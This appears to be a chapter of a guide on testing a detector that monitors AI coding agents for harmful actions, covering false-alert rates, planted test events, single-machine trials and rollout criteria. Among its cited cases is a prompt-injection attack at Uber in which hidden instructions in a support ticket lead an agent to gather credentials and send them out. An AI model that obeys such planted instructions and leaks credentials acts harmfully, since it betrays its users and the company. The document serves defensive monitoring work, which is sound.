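Even a good detector may produce mostly false alerts if harmful actions are rare enough. The example fleet's 50 agents take 20,000 actions a day. Suppose that one of those actions is harmful, that the detector has a recall of 80% and that its false positive rate is 0.1%. On an average day it would raise:

- 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 true alerts
- 19,999 × 0.001 ≈ 20 false alerts

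Precision is therefore 0.8 / 20.8, or about 4%. Even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless actions, 96% of its alerts are false.

Axelsson applied this argument to software that looks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is how common something is, and the fallacy is to ignore it when interpreting a positive result. Axelsson begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

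He then imagines a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real even if the software caught every intrusion. The software would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

The same calculation for the example fleet shows how much depends on the false positive rate:

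| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | 80% |

Improving recall helps much less. If the detector caught every harmful action but still had a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would rise only from about 4% to 5%.

Axelsson argues that low precision does harm even when the reviewer has time to read every alert, because people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. No one had tested this with intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that many would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. His figure of two intrusions a day was also an assumption, as is the example fleet's one harmful action. If the fleet had ten harmful actions a day, precision would be about 29%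 with the same detector.

False positive rates also depend on what the detector counts. If the example agents' 20,000 daily actions formed 1,000 sessions of 20, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions would raise only about one false alert a day. With one harmful session a day and 80% recall, its precision would be about 44%. A vendor's claim of "0.1% false positives" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor says whether the figure refers to actions, sessions or something else.

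### False positives in live traffic

Anthropic has tested its jailbreak classifiers in shadow mode, where they flag real traffic but cannot block it. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to give dangerous help that it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newer system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in shadow mode, compared with 0.38% reported for the earlier system. These rates include both correct and false flags.

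The false positive rate also depends on the material. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on the earlier system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally did better, which suggests that the errors were partly due to the classifier's limited ability. A developer whose work involves difficult material that resembles an attack could get far more false alerts than a colleague using the same detector.

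### Uber's benchmark and its live alerts

Uber's detector, ADR, shows how much a benchmark can differ from live use. A language model quickly screens each session and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies. Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks averaging 28.5 tool calls each. ADR flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks and caught 28 of the 42 attacks. Three other detectors flagged between 30 and 40 of the same harmless tasks.

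In live use at Uber, which lasted over ten months and reached more than 7,200 machines, 49% of ADR's alerts were false.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. One is that the benchmark was designed to cover many kinds of attack, not to match how often they happen. About 14% of its tasks were attacks, whereas most kinds of attack were extremely rare at Uber. That rarity would lower the precision of any detector that sometimes flags harmless work, but it can't explain the gap alone, because a detector that truly never did so would have 100% precision however rare attacks were.

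The second reason, that live work is more complicated, probably explains more. Many of Uber's false alerts involved large codebases, whereas the benchmark's harmless tasks came from existing benchmarks or were variations that GPT-4 wrote on them. Results also differed between benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, ADR caught all 38 attacks but wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, or 5.5%.

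Volume could add to the problem. A classifier with a false positive rate of about 1% could still produce no false positives in 260 tasks. Uber's system processed over 10,000 sessions a day, and a 1% rate at that volume would mean about 100 false alerts daily.

Li and colleagues' last reason is that many of the "false" alerts were cautious referrals of complex sessions, which an analyst then judged harmless. They distinguish these from false positives as the benchmark defines them. This is fair when judging the model, since its designers may have wanted it to refer hard cases to a person. But the analyst still has to read the session, so the example team should count such alerts as false when estimating the reviewer's workload.

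A much narrower detector at Uber, which Li and colleagues wrote to stop credentials from leaving the company in prompts, did better. It looks for the typical patterns and randomness of passwords and keys. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. This figure doesn't cover ADR's general alerts. Credentials often have a recognisable format, while deciding whether an agent has misused a tool requires knowing what the user wanted. Precision also doesn't measure how many credentials the check missed.

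### Why live data cannot measure recall

The canary may meet no harmful actions at all during the trial, which would leave the team with no recall to measure. If one action in 20,000 is harmful, its 8,000 live actions would include 0.4 harmful ones on average. The probability of seeing none is:

*e*<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.67

So there is a two-in-three chance of this. If only one harmful action occurs and the detector catches it, the measured recall is 100%, but it is based on a single case. The canary would need about 1,500 working days, or roughly six years, to produce 30 harmful actions, and someone would still have to find the ones that raised no alert.

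Collecting more data doesn't by itself show whether the alerts are right. According to Tarre, OpenAI used a language model to monitor tens of millions of trajectories, or records of work, from its internal coding agents over the five months before March 2026. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system with attacks. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. The low alert rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed misbehavior.

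OpenAI did have one independent check, which was to compare the monitor's alerts with the interactions employees reported through other channels. The monitor had flagged all of those interactions, as well as some that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, and the example team could make the same comparison if developers report any problems themselves. But employees can only report what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss subtle misbehaviour. Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

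### Reading a sample of unflagged actions

The team should still read some of the actions that raised no alert. If a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds nothing harmful, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged actions are harmful. This is a weak guarantee, because 1% of the canary's unflagged actions would be about 80 missed problems in 20 days.

The sample of 300 is also unlikely to include a rare miss. With 80% recall, the team would expect only 0.08 missed harmful actions in the whole live period, and the chance that the sample includes one is about 0.3%. Even a useless detector would almost always have a sample with no misses. Axelsson describes this as the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however poor the detector.

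The sample can reveal large, systematic failures. For example, a reviewer might notice that the detector never flags an agent that regularly copies customer records to an outside service. The sample can also reveal actions that the detector never scored because some telemetry was missing.

A second sample, taken from actions that scored just below the threshold, is more likely to contain misses. The team should keep its results separate because these actions are not typical. If the detector has a quick first stage, the second sample should include actions that this stage dismissed. When Li and colleagues removed ADR's quick screening and sent every task to the slower model, recall on their benchmark rose from 67% to 81%, with two false positives. Reading alerts would not have revealed that the quick stage was discarding attacks before the slower model saw them.

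One reviewer has to handle each live alert promptly, but a second reviewer can work later, without knowing which actions raised alerts. The team can mix the 8 alerts with the 300 random actions, remove the scores and show every action in the same format. If the second reviewer labels a flagged action harmless and an almost identical unflagged one harmful, the definitions probably need more work.

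### Planted test events

To measure recall, the team has to create harmful-looking events whose correct label it already knows. An agent could send a dummy password to an outside address the team controls, or follow hidden instructions in a document the team wrote. Nothing of value leaves the company, but the detector receives much the same input as in a real attack.

Suppose the team plants 30 events and the detector catches all of them. Its recall could still be below 100%, because a slightly worse detector might also catch 30 in a row by luck. If recall is *r*, the probability of catching all 30 is *r*<sup>30</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives:

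*r* = 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.90

The team can therefore be 95% confident that recall is at least about 90% for events like these. With 29 caught, the lower bound falls to about 85%, and with 28, to about 80%.

This calculation assumes the 30 events are independent tests. Thirty passwords in the same format are close to one test repeated 30 times. If the team instead uses six kinds of event with five versions of each, the detector may catch every version of one kind and none of another. In the worst case, there are only six independent results, and catching all six gives a lower bound of 61%.

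The bound also applies only to the kinds of event that the team planted. ADR caught all nine benchmark attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. A team that tested only those nine would have calculated a lower bound of 72%, although ADR's recall over all 42 attacks was 67%. Axelsson describes a similar problem in an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the American military research agency, where detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

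The planted events should therefore include some that the detector's developers have not seen. Company security testers are a good source of these. At Uber, Li and colleagues reproduced a published attack in which a malicious email automatically creates a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When a developer's agent reads the ticket, the agent collects credentials from local files and sends them out over the web. ADR flagged the hidden instructions, the access to the credentials and the outgoing data. One detected attack isn't enough to measure recall, but an attack with several steps is a more realistic test than a password in a text file.

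### Testing the reviewer too

Planted events can test both the detector and the person reading its alerts. If the detector catches 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer recognises 80% of those as harmful, together they find 72%. To measure this, someone other than the reviewer must choose the events and keep the list private until the reviewer has labelled them.

If all 30 alerts from planted events go to the reviewer, the test makes the reviewer's job easier than it would be across the fleet. In the example, the reviewer would see 30 real-looking attacks and about 8 false alerts, so nearly four alerts in five would deserve attention. With the fleet's expected precision of 4%, the reviewer would see one true alert in every 26 and might be much less attentive. It is better to send only a few planted events through the normal queue and check the rest in the detector's log.

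The team should use the original notice to tell the canary's user that test events will occur, but not when. As with the switch-on tests, it should keep these events and their follow-up actions out of the trial's figures, including the precision estimate. It also needs to warn whoever runs the company's other security tools, or a dummy leak may set off a real emergency response.

### Harmless events that look harmful

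A detector can catch every planted attack by flagging far too much. *Detecting Shadow AI* includes a good test for this, although its detector looks for unapproved AI agents rather than harmful actions. Canale and Soulis built three "behavioural twins", harmless programs that behave exactly like an agent but connect to an ordinary service instead of a language model. For example, one keeps a command shell open and repeatedly contacts PyPI, a public library of Python software.

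Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads five times on one workstation. Two simple rules checked for a program that had a secure web connection and had started a command shell. Both rules flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads: all three twins and a routine software package installation. On the author's own computer, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. Their detector, which also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, flagged none of the 9 harmless workloads and caught all 12 agents in most runs.

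The perfect score should be treated with some caution. An earlier version of the detector flagged one of the harmless workloads, a script that had merely inherited a setting for an AI service. Another version missed four of the agents. Canale and Soulis fixed both problems and reran the same tests, and they acknowledge that those cases no longer show how the detector would perform on new cases. They also say that results from one machine don't establish rates for a fleet.

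Timing also made the tests easier. The detector scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when the evidence was still fresh. One of the 12 agents connected only intermittently, and the detector found it in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. The difference came from timing, not user rights. The scans and the agent's connections both followed regular schedules, so each run checked at nearly the same point in the agent's cycle. When Canale and Soulis scanned at random intervals instead, the detector found the agent in 15 of 40 scans. Planted events should therefore happen at random times, including when the machine is busy, because repeating a test at the same moment may only repeat the same chance result.

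The example team can pair each planted attack with a harmless twin, a similar action that the user wants. If the attack sends a dummy password to an outside address, the twin could send one to the company's own password manager at the user's request. If the attack deletes a folder the user wanted to keep, the twin could delete one the user asked the agent to remove. A detector that catches all 30 attacks but also flags 25 of the 30 twins is probably reacting to passwords and deletions in general. The twins are deliberately difficult, so the share flagged is not an estimate of the detector's false positive rate on ordinary work.

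## What one machine can say about the rest

The trial has measured how the detector performs on the canary, but the team wants to know what would happen on the other 49 workstations. An uneventful month on one machine can easily seem like stronger evidence about the others than it is.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Suppose the team later wants the detector to block actions that score 0.95 or more, above the alert threshold of 0.8. During the 20 live days, the canary's agent took about 8,000 harmless actions. A few raised false alerts, but none reached 0.95, so the detector would not have wrongly blocked any of them. The true wrongful-block rate could still be higher than zero, because a detector that wrongly blocked 1 harmless action in 10,000 would have a 45% chance of blocking none in 8,000.

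In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a simple way to work out how high the rate could still be. If each harmless action has a probability *p* of being wrongly blocked, and the actions are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

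(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The canary had no wrongful blocks in 8,000 actions, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the wrongful-block rate at 3/8,000, or 3.75 per 10,000. The whole fleet takes 20,000 actions a day, so the canary's record is still compatible with up to 7.5 wrongful blocks a day across the fleet.

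Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to caution surgeons who claimed no serious complications. In the published series of keyhole operations they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%, depending on the size of the series. They recommend the rule for samples of more than 30, though even for a sample of 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%.

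The figure of 7.5 is an upper limit, so a team that uses it as a forecast will probably be too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these limits can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. For example, the team might reject a useful detector because of wrongful blocks that would almost never happen. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. If the team multiplied 7.5 by a similar upper limit on the share of blocks that ruin somebody's work, the result would be much more cautious than the 95% level suggests.

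A best guess is harder to calculate because it depends on what the team believed beforehand. If the team thought all rates equally likely, the standard formula adds one event to the count and two to the total, which gives 1/8,002, or about 2.5 wrongful blocks a day across the fleet. The half-event method that Williams and colleagues used gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using real prior information, which for the example team would include the offline tests.

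Assuming that the rate is zero would be worse than any of these. *The First Positive* shows that, for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000, a false positive rate of only 1 in 13,000 reduces a test's precision from 100% to 4.9%. A fairly large trial could easily miss a false positive rate that low.

### Actions that come in sessions

The rule of three assumes that the 8,000 actions are independent. But the canary's agent took them in about 400 sessions of 20, and wrongful blocks could come in bursts, as alerts do. If the detector misclassifies one harmless database command as an attack, it may do the same with the next ten.

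Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, a term that Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. If each session has *m* actions and *ρ* is the correlation between actions in the same session, then:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Dividing the number of actions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent actions that would be equally informative. With 20 actions a session and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 8,000 actions are therefore as informative as about 760 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 7.5 wrongful blocks a day to about 79.

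| Correlation within sessions | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper limit on wrongful blocks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8,000 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2,760 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 760 | 79 |
| 1 | 20 | 400 | 150 |

These corrections are approximate. The design effect describes how much clustering increases the variance of an average, so putting the effective sample size into the rule of three is a shortcut. The formula also assumes that all sessions have the same length. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* gives an extreme example of the effect of unequal sizes, in which a trial comparing two groups of 50 patients has more statistical power than one comparing a group of 99 with a single patient. A few very long sessions could make the canary's data less informative than the table suggests.

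The correlation is also a guess, because the canary had no wrongful blocks to estimate it from. When wrongful blocks are rare, the correlation is roughly the chance that a second action in a session would be wrongly blocked if the first one was. A value of 0.5 means that one wrongful block would typically come with nine or ten more in the same session, which is plausible for an agent that keeps retrying but probably too high for most work. The team could estimate it better from the false alerts in the fleet-wide replay, although alerts at 0.8 may cluster differently from scores above 0.95.

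Counting sessions instead of actions avoids the problem. None of the canary's 400 sessions contained a wrongful block, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75% of sessions. At the fleet's 1,000 sessions a day, up to 7.5 could be interrupted daily, however closely the actions within a session are related. The team might also find this number more useful, since a developer whose agent stops ten times in one session experiences it as a single disruption.

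The sessions aren't independent, because they all come from one developer, who may have spent the whole month on the same project. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. Donner and Klar (2004), in *Pitfalls of and Controversies in Cluster Randomization Trials*, describe it as well known that standard statistical methods become invalid if the analysis treats each person in such a trial as a separate unit. Similarly, for questions about the fleet, the test machine counts as one unit, as a clinic does in those trials.

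### Why more days on one machine don't help

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) defines it as testing for a treatment's effect when only the samples, not the treatment, have been repeated, or when the repetitions aren't independent. Hurlbert found it in 27% of the 176 field experiments he examined, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

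In one of his examples, a researcher studying how fast leaves rot in a lake fills eight small nylon bags with maple leaves, puts them all at one spot where the water is a metre deep, and weighs what remains a month later. The bags give a good estimate of the rate at that spot but no information about how it varies from place to place at the same depth, so they are weak evidence about the whole lake. Adding 80 more bags at the same spot wouldn't change this. The canary's actions are like those bags because they all come from one machine, so recording more of them doesn't show how results vary between machines.

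More samples can even make a wrong conclusion more likely. Hurlbert imagines a field whose two halves have slightly different numbers of beetles, 52 and 50 per square metre. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles and compares the two. With 3 samples from each half, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds an effect about 6% of the time. With 30 samples this rises to 16%, and with enough samples it approaches 100%, because the test eventually detects the difference that existed before spraying. If the researcher instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

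A single-machine trial can still be useful. Hurlbert accepts that an experiment with one treated unit may be the best option when repetition is very expensive, when the expected effect is large or when a rough estimate is enough. A canary often meets all three conditions. He objects to using statistical tests to make such results seem more rigorous than they are. The team can report that the detector ran for 20 days on one workstation without a wrongful block, but it shouldn't attach a 95% confidence level to a claim about all 50 workstations.

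Schank and Koehnle argue in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that the idea of pseudoreplication became one of the most influential rules in ecology and animal behaviour research with very little critical analysis. Hurlbert himself later pointed out that some experiments without repeated treatments allow valid tests. The placebo test is arguably one of these, but it tests only whether the detector changed the canary, not whether it would change the other machines in the same way.

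### Variation within and between machines

Two kinds of variation affect how well the canary predicts the fleet. Within-machine variation is the chance element in one machine's results, which would differ if the same developer did similar work for another month. Between-machine variation is the difference between machines' true long-run rates. If the team chooses machines at random and uses their average alert rate to estimate the fleet's, the variance of that estimate is approximately:

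*B*/*k* + *W*/(*k* × *t*)

*B* is the between-machine variance, *W* is the within-machine variance of one machine's rate over 20 working days, *k* is the number of machines, and *t* is the length of the trial in 20-day periods. A longer trial reduces only the second term, while more machines reduce both.

In the earlier example of replay over the whole fleet, the average was 2 alerts per 1,000 actions. The machines' true rates had a standard deviation of about 1 per 1,000, and chance variation over 20 days had a standard deviation of 0.5 per 1,000. Squaring the two standard deviations gives *B* = 1 and *W* = 0.25.

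| Trial | Between-machine part | Within-machine part | Standard deviation of the estimate, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine for 20 days | 1 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 1 machine for 80 days | 1 | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| 4 machines for 5 days each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 4 machines for 20 days each | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Extending the canary's trial from one month to four barely improves the estimate. Spreading the original 20 machine-days over four workstations, five days each, improves it much more. However, five days may be too short to find a slow memory leak, so this approach is better for estimating an alert rate than for finding side effects.

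The team could fill in this table only because it had telemetry from all 50 machines. The canary alone gives no information about *B*, because measuring how much machines differ requires at least two. Its daily results show how much one machine varies over time, and a longer trial measures that more precisely. Another machine's rate could be the same as the canary's or ten times higher without changing the canary's data, so Canale and Soulis were right not to claim fleet-wide rates from one workstation.

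### The chance of including an affected machine

Averages can also hide problems that affect only a few machines. Suppose the detector crashes the coding agent on 5 of the 50 workstations because it conflicts with a container program that only those 5 use. If the team chooses one canary at random, it has a 10% chance of picking a machine that would show the fault.

With more machines, the team can calculate the chance of missing the problem one choice at a time. The first machine is unaffected with probability 45/50. If it is, 44 unaffected machines remain among 49, so the second is unaffected with probability 44/49, and so on. For five machines:

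45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 ≈ 0.58

The chance of including at least one affected machine is therefore 42%. In general, if *K* of the fleet's *N* machines have the problem and the team picks *k* machines without choosing any of them twice:

P(at least one affected) = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

C(*N*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*.

| Machines with the detector | Problem on 5 of 50 machines | Problem on 1 of 50 machines |
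|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 42% | 10% |
| 15 | 85% | 30% |
| 22 | 95% | 44% |

The team would need to test 22 of the 50 machines for a 95% chance of including at least one of the five affected machines. The rule of three gives 30, because 3/30 is 10%, but it assumes a very large population. In a fleet of 50, each unaffected machine the team picks makes the next pick more likely to be an affected one.

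By the same formula, if a problem affected 47 of the 50 machines, a randomly chosen canary would still have a 6% chance of being unaffected. At the usual 95% confidence level, one trouble-free canary therefore lets the team rule out only problems that affect at least 48 machines.

These percentages assume that the team chooses at random from the whole fleet, but in the example the team chose at random only from the typical machines. If the container program makes a workstation untypical, the team had no chance of choosing an affected machine. This is a disadvantage of starting with a typical machine, though it doesn't make the choice wrong. The calculation also assumes that the problem will appear on an affected machine during the trial. If the crash occurs only during a large build, and an affected machine has a 50% chance of running one in 20 days, the chance of detecting the problem with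 a single canary falls from 10% to 5%.

### A deliberately varied handful

A team that wants to find problems with five machines might do better to choose them deliberately than at random. If a fleet has five kinds of workstation and ten of each, five machines chosen at random have a 31% chance of including none of the ten Linux laptops.

Statisticians have argued about a similar question since the early twentieth century. William Gosset preferred to spread treatments evenly across a field. Ronald Fisher insisted on assigning them at random, because only then could the researcher know the exact probability of a false result. Hurlbert mostly sides with Gosset when experiments are small. He calculates that randomly assigning two treatments to three plots each has a 10% chance of putting all the plots of one treatment at one end of the field. He would accept an approximate error rate to avoid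 a bad layout like that.

Later simulations give this some support. *Covariate-constrained randomization in cluster randomized 2x2 factorial trials* compared ordinary random assignment of 8 or 12 clinics with a version that allowed only well-balanced assignments. The restricted version gave less variable estimates with almost no bias, but in one difficult case with 8 clinics it had a 24% chance of detecting a real effect, compared with 33% for ordinary randomisation. Both this work and Hurlbert's argument are only indirect evidence here, because they concern how to divide units between treatments, not how to choose which machines to test.

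For the example fleet, the best method is to combine the two by picking one machine at random from each of the five kinds. How much this helps depends on whether the problem follows the kinds:

- If all five affected machines are Linux laptops, the Linux pick has a 50% chance of being one of them, compared with 42% for five machines chosen at random from the whole fleet.
- If each kind has one affected machine, the chance is 41%, almost the same as with purely random choice.
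- If the team had treated the five users of the container program as a separate kind, it would have been certain to include one.

The method therefore helps a lot when the team groups the machines well and does little harm otherwise. The team should avoid picking the individual machines by hand, because it would tend to choose machines whose users are easy to work with, and nobody could then calculate the chance of missing a problem. If the kinds differ in size, the team also has to weight the results. For example, if the sample includes one of 30 ordinary laptops and one of 5 database machines, a simple average would give the database machine far too much influence on the fleet's estimated alert rate.

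### Replay on the passive machines

The team already has records from every machine and can use them for replay scoring without installing anything. Over the 20 live days, the 49 passive machines recorded about 392,000 actions. The team can run the frozen detector over all of them and have a reviewer check every action that scores 0.95 or more. If the reviewer finds none of those harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.15 wrongful blocks a day for the fleet. With the same design effect of 10.5, the limit is about 1.6 a day, compared with 79 from the canary alone.

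Replay also removes most of the uncertainty about how results vary between machines. The team has scored the work of all 50 developers, so it doesn't need a 22-machine sample to find five whose ordinary work the detector mistakes for attacks. If the detector would wrongly block actions 4 times a day on each of those five machines and never on the rest, the replay would show this, and the team could fix the cause before any of the five had the detector.

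This is a strong argument for replay, and it largely answers the objection that one canary is too few to test for false alerts. The canary is still necessary because it is the only machine where the team can compare replayed alerts with live ones. If the two match, the team has some reason to trust replay on other machines, but that comparison also comes from only one machine. A passive machine with an older version of the coding agent might leave out a field that the detector needs, and its replay could then show few alerts only because data was missing. The team should check that each machine's telemetry is complete before treating a lack of alerts as evidence.

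Replay covers only work that has already happened, so it can't predict alerts from a project that starts next month. It also carries a privacy risk, because the company has to keep the original text of 50 people's prompts until the replay is finished.

More importantly, a replay can't test what the live detector does to the machine. It would miss:

- crashes and conflicts with other software
- added delay, and memory use that grows over several days
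- hooks that fail to pass an action to the detector
- what the agent or developer does after an alert or a block

Only machines running the live detector can reveal these problems, and the example team has one. A replay over all 50 workstations could show no problems even if the detector would crash the agent on five of them. The canary would still have at most a 10% chance of revealing that fault.

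Measuring the detector's speed during a replay wouldn't solve this. Google describes a related weakness in traffic teeing, where the new version of a program handles copies of real requests. If the old and new versions share a cache (a temporary store of recent answers), the new version may reuse answers the old one has just stored and appear faster than it is. A detector that looks up software packages could also appear too fast if the replay used a cache that the live canary had already filled.

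The team could look for some side effects on spare computers by setting up one copy of each unusual workstation, installing the detector and having a script send it thousands of artificial actions. That might well reveal the conflict with the container program before any developer encountered it. Google considers this kind of artificial load good for exercising a program's code but poor for reproducing the conditions that build up in real use, and warns that some faults appear only during events the script leaves out. A spare computer that has been running for an hour has none of the half-finished builds, full disks and forgotten background programs found on a developer's machine.

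## Deciding whether to add machines

The people who decide whether to install the detector on more machines are often the people who built it or argued for buying it. After 20 live days they will have a handful of alerts and some noisy measurements, which they could interpret in many ways. Few alerts could mean that the detector is accurate, or that it misses almost everything. The team should therefore write the expansion rule before anyone reads the live data, while nobody knows which of its conditions the detector will fail.

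Medical researchers have the same problem when they use a small pilot study to decide whether to run a full trial. In *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) advise setting the criteria for going ahead before the pilot begins, because researchers who set them afterwards may be too optimistic about what it showed. Caution can also distort the decision. Wu reports that useful defences on his system had stalled permanently in shadow mode.

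Published sources give few actual thresholds. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard way to record how people and AI agents work together. It lists evidence to collect before giving an agent more freedom, such as how often people override it, but sets no thresholds because they depend on the field. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks what customers ask AI agents and what the agents answer. Each new policy must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and a person must approve it, but the paper gives a figure only for speed. The example team therefore has to choose its own numbers and write down a reason for each.

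### The five conditions

The example team will add machines only if all of these are true:

1. The detector ran throughout the trial.
2. It did not harm the machine by more than a stated margin.
3. The expected alerts fit within the reviewers' time.
4. No false alert kept recurring without an explanation.
5. The detector caught the planted events.

A program's own success messages are poor evidence that it ran. On Wu's system, a scan for leaked secrets printed the same "no leaks" message whether it had found nothing or had failed to run. Another check marked two measures of service quality as passed although nobody had measured them. The example team should never count a missing measurement as a pass. It should also compare the number of actions the detector scored with the number in the telemetry, and send one harmless test event at a random time each day.

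The team should calculate the alert work for the machines it is about to add, because one canary's alerts are usually manageable. The example canary raised only 8 in 20 days. But the replay over the whole fleet averaged 2 alerts per 1,000 actions, so five machines would raise about 4 a day and 50 machines about 40. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer with one free hour a day could handle the 40 minutes of work from five machines, but not the nearly 7 hours from 50.

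A recurring false alert is more worrying than several unrelated ones, since it may appear on every machine where people do similar work. The team could count a false alert as recurring if the same cause produces one on three or more days. The reviewers need to understand the cause before they can look for it in the fleet's replay and estimate how many alerts it would add.

A detector that runs but catches very little could easily pass the conditions on harm, workload and recurring false alerts. The example rule therefore also requires it to catch at least 28 of the 30 planted events, which corresponds to the lower bound of about 80% recall calculated earlier.

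### How much activity the trial needs

The example rule requires 20 working days with the detector running and at least 6,000 scored actions, including 1,000 shell commands and 300 web requests, because 20 days without an alert are weak evidence if the agent did little work. Even 300 web requests without a false alert would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1% for such requests, by the rule of three.

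The minimum for each kind of action matters because a rollout can go smoothly without testing the part that is broken. According to Google's report on its June 2025 outage, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers added a new feature for checking usage quotas on 29 May and released it region by region. The faulty code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, which nobody made during the rollout. When somebody made one on 12 June, customers of Google's cloud services began to get errors. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of outage reports, some about Spotify and Discord. Similarly, if the canary's agent never installs a software package, its clean record provides no evidence about package installs.

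If the canary hasn't reached the minimum by the end of the live period, the team should extend the period until it does. The team should not extend the trial just to get better results, since a team that continues until the numbers improve will eventually get good ones by chance. Because the length of the trial may change, it is better to express limits as rates, such as alerts per day. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* similarly recommends monthly patient recruitment targets for each centre instead of a total by a fixed date, because nobody can predict when centres will open.

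### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

In the earlier comparison, the canary's failure rate rose by 0.8 per 1,000 actions more than the passive machines' average, with a p-value of 0.30. The lack of a significant increase doesn't show that the detector is safe. A high p-value means only that the data don't contradict the assumption of no effect, and data from one canary rarely contradict it, because the placebo test often misses even a large increase.

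This mistake is common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites Greene and colleagues' review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence after a test merely found no significant difference. This reasoning also favors weak trials, because a shorter trial with noisier data is less likely to find a difference.

### Non-inferiority tests

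In a non-inferiority test, the team assumes that the detector does unacceptable harm and needs evidence to reject that assumption. It chooses a margin, which is the smallest harm it would consider unacceptable, and then calculates a confidence interval for the detector's effect. The detector passes only if the whole interval is better than the margin. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) gives an example with a margin of 10%. A treatment passes if its interval runs from 7% worse to 1% better, but not if it runs from 15% worse to 9% better.

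The passive machines show how much a machine's results vary without a detector. If *d* is the canary's change minus the passive machines' average change, and *s* is the standard deviation of the 49 passive machines' changes, an approximate 95% interval for the effect is:

*d* ± 2.01 × *s* × √(1 + 1/49)

The 2.01 comes from the t-distribution, and the 1/49 allows for uncertainty in the passive machines' average. The formula assumes the changes are roughly normally distributed and the canary is no more variable than the other machines.

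Suppose the team won't accept an extra delay of 250 milliseconds per tool call, which would add 100 seconds to a day of 400 actions. It also won't accept 2 extra failures per 1,000 actions. The results might be:

| Measure | Margin | *d* | *s* | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tool-call time | 250 ms | 40 ms | 60 ms | −82 to 162 ms | Pass |
| Failed actions per 1,000 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −2.2 to 3.8 | Inconclusive |

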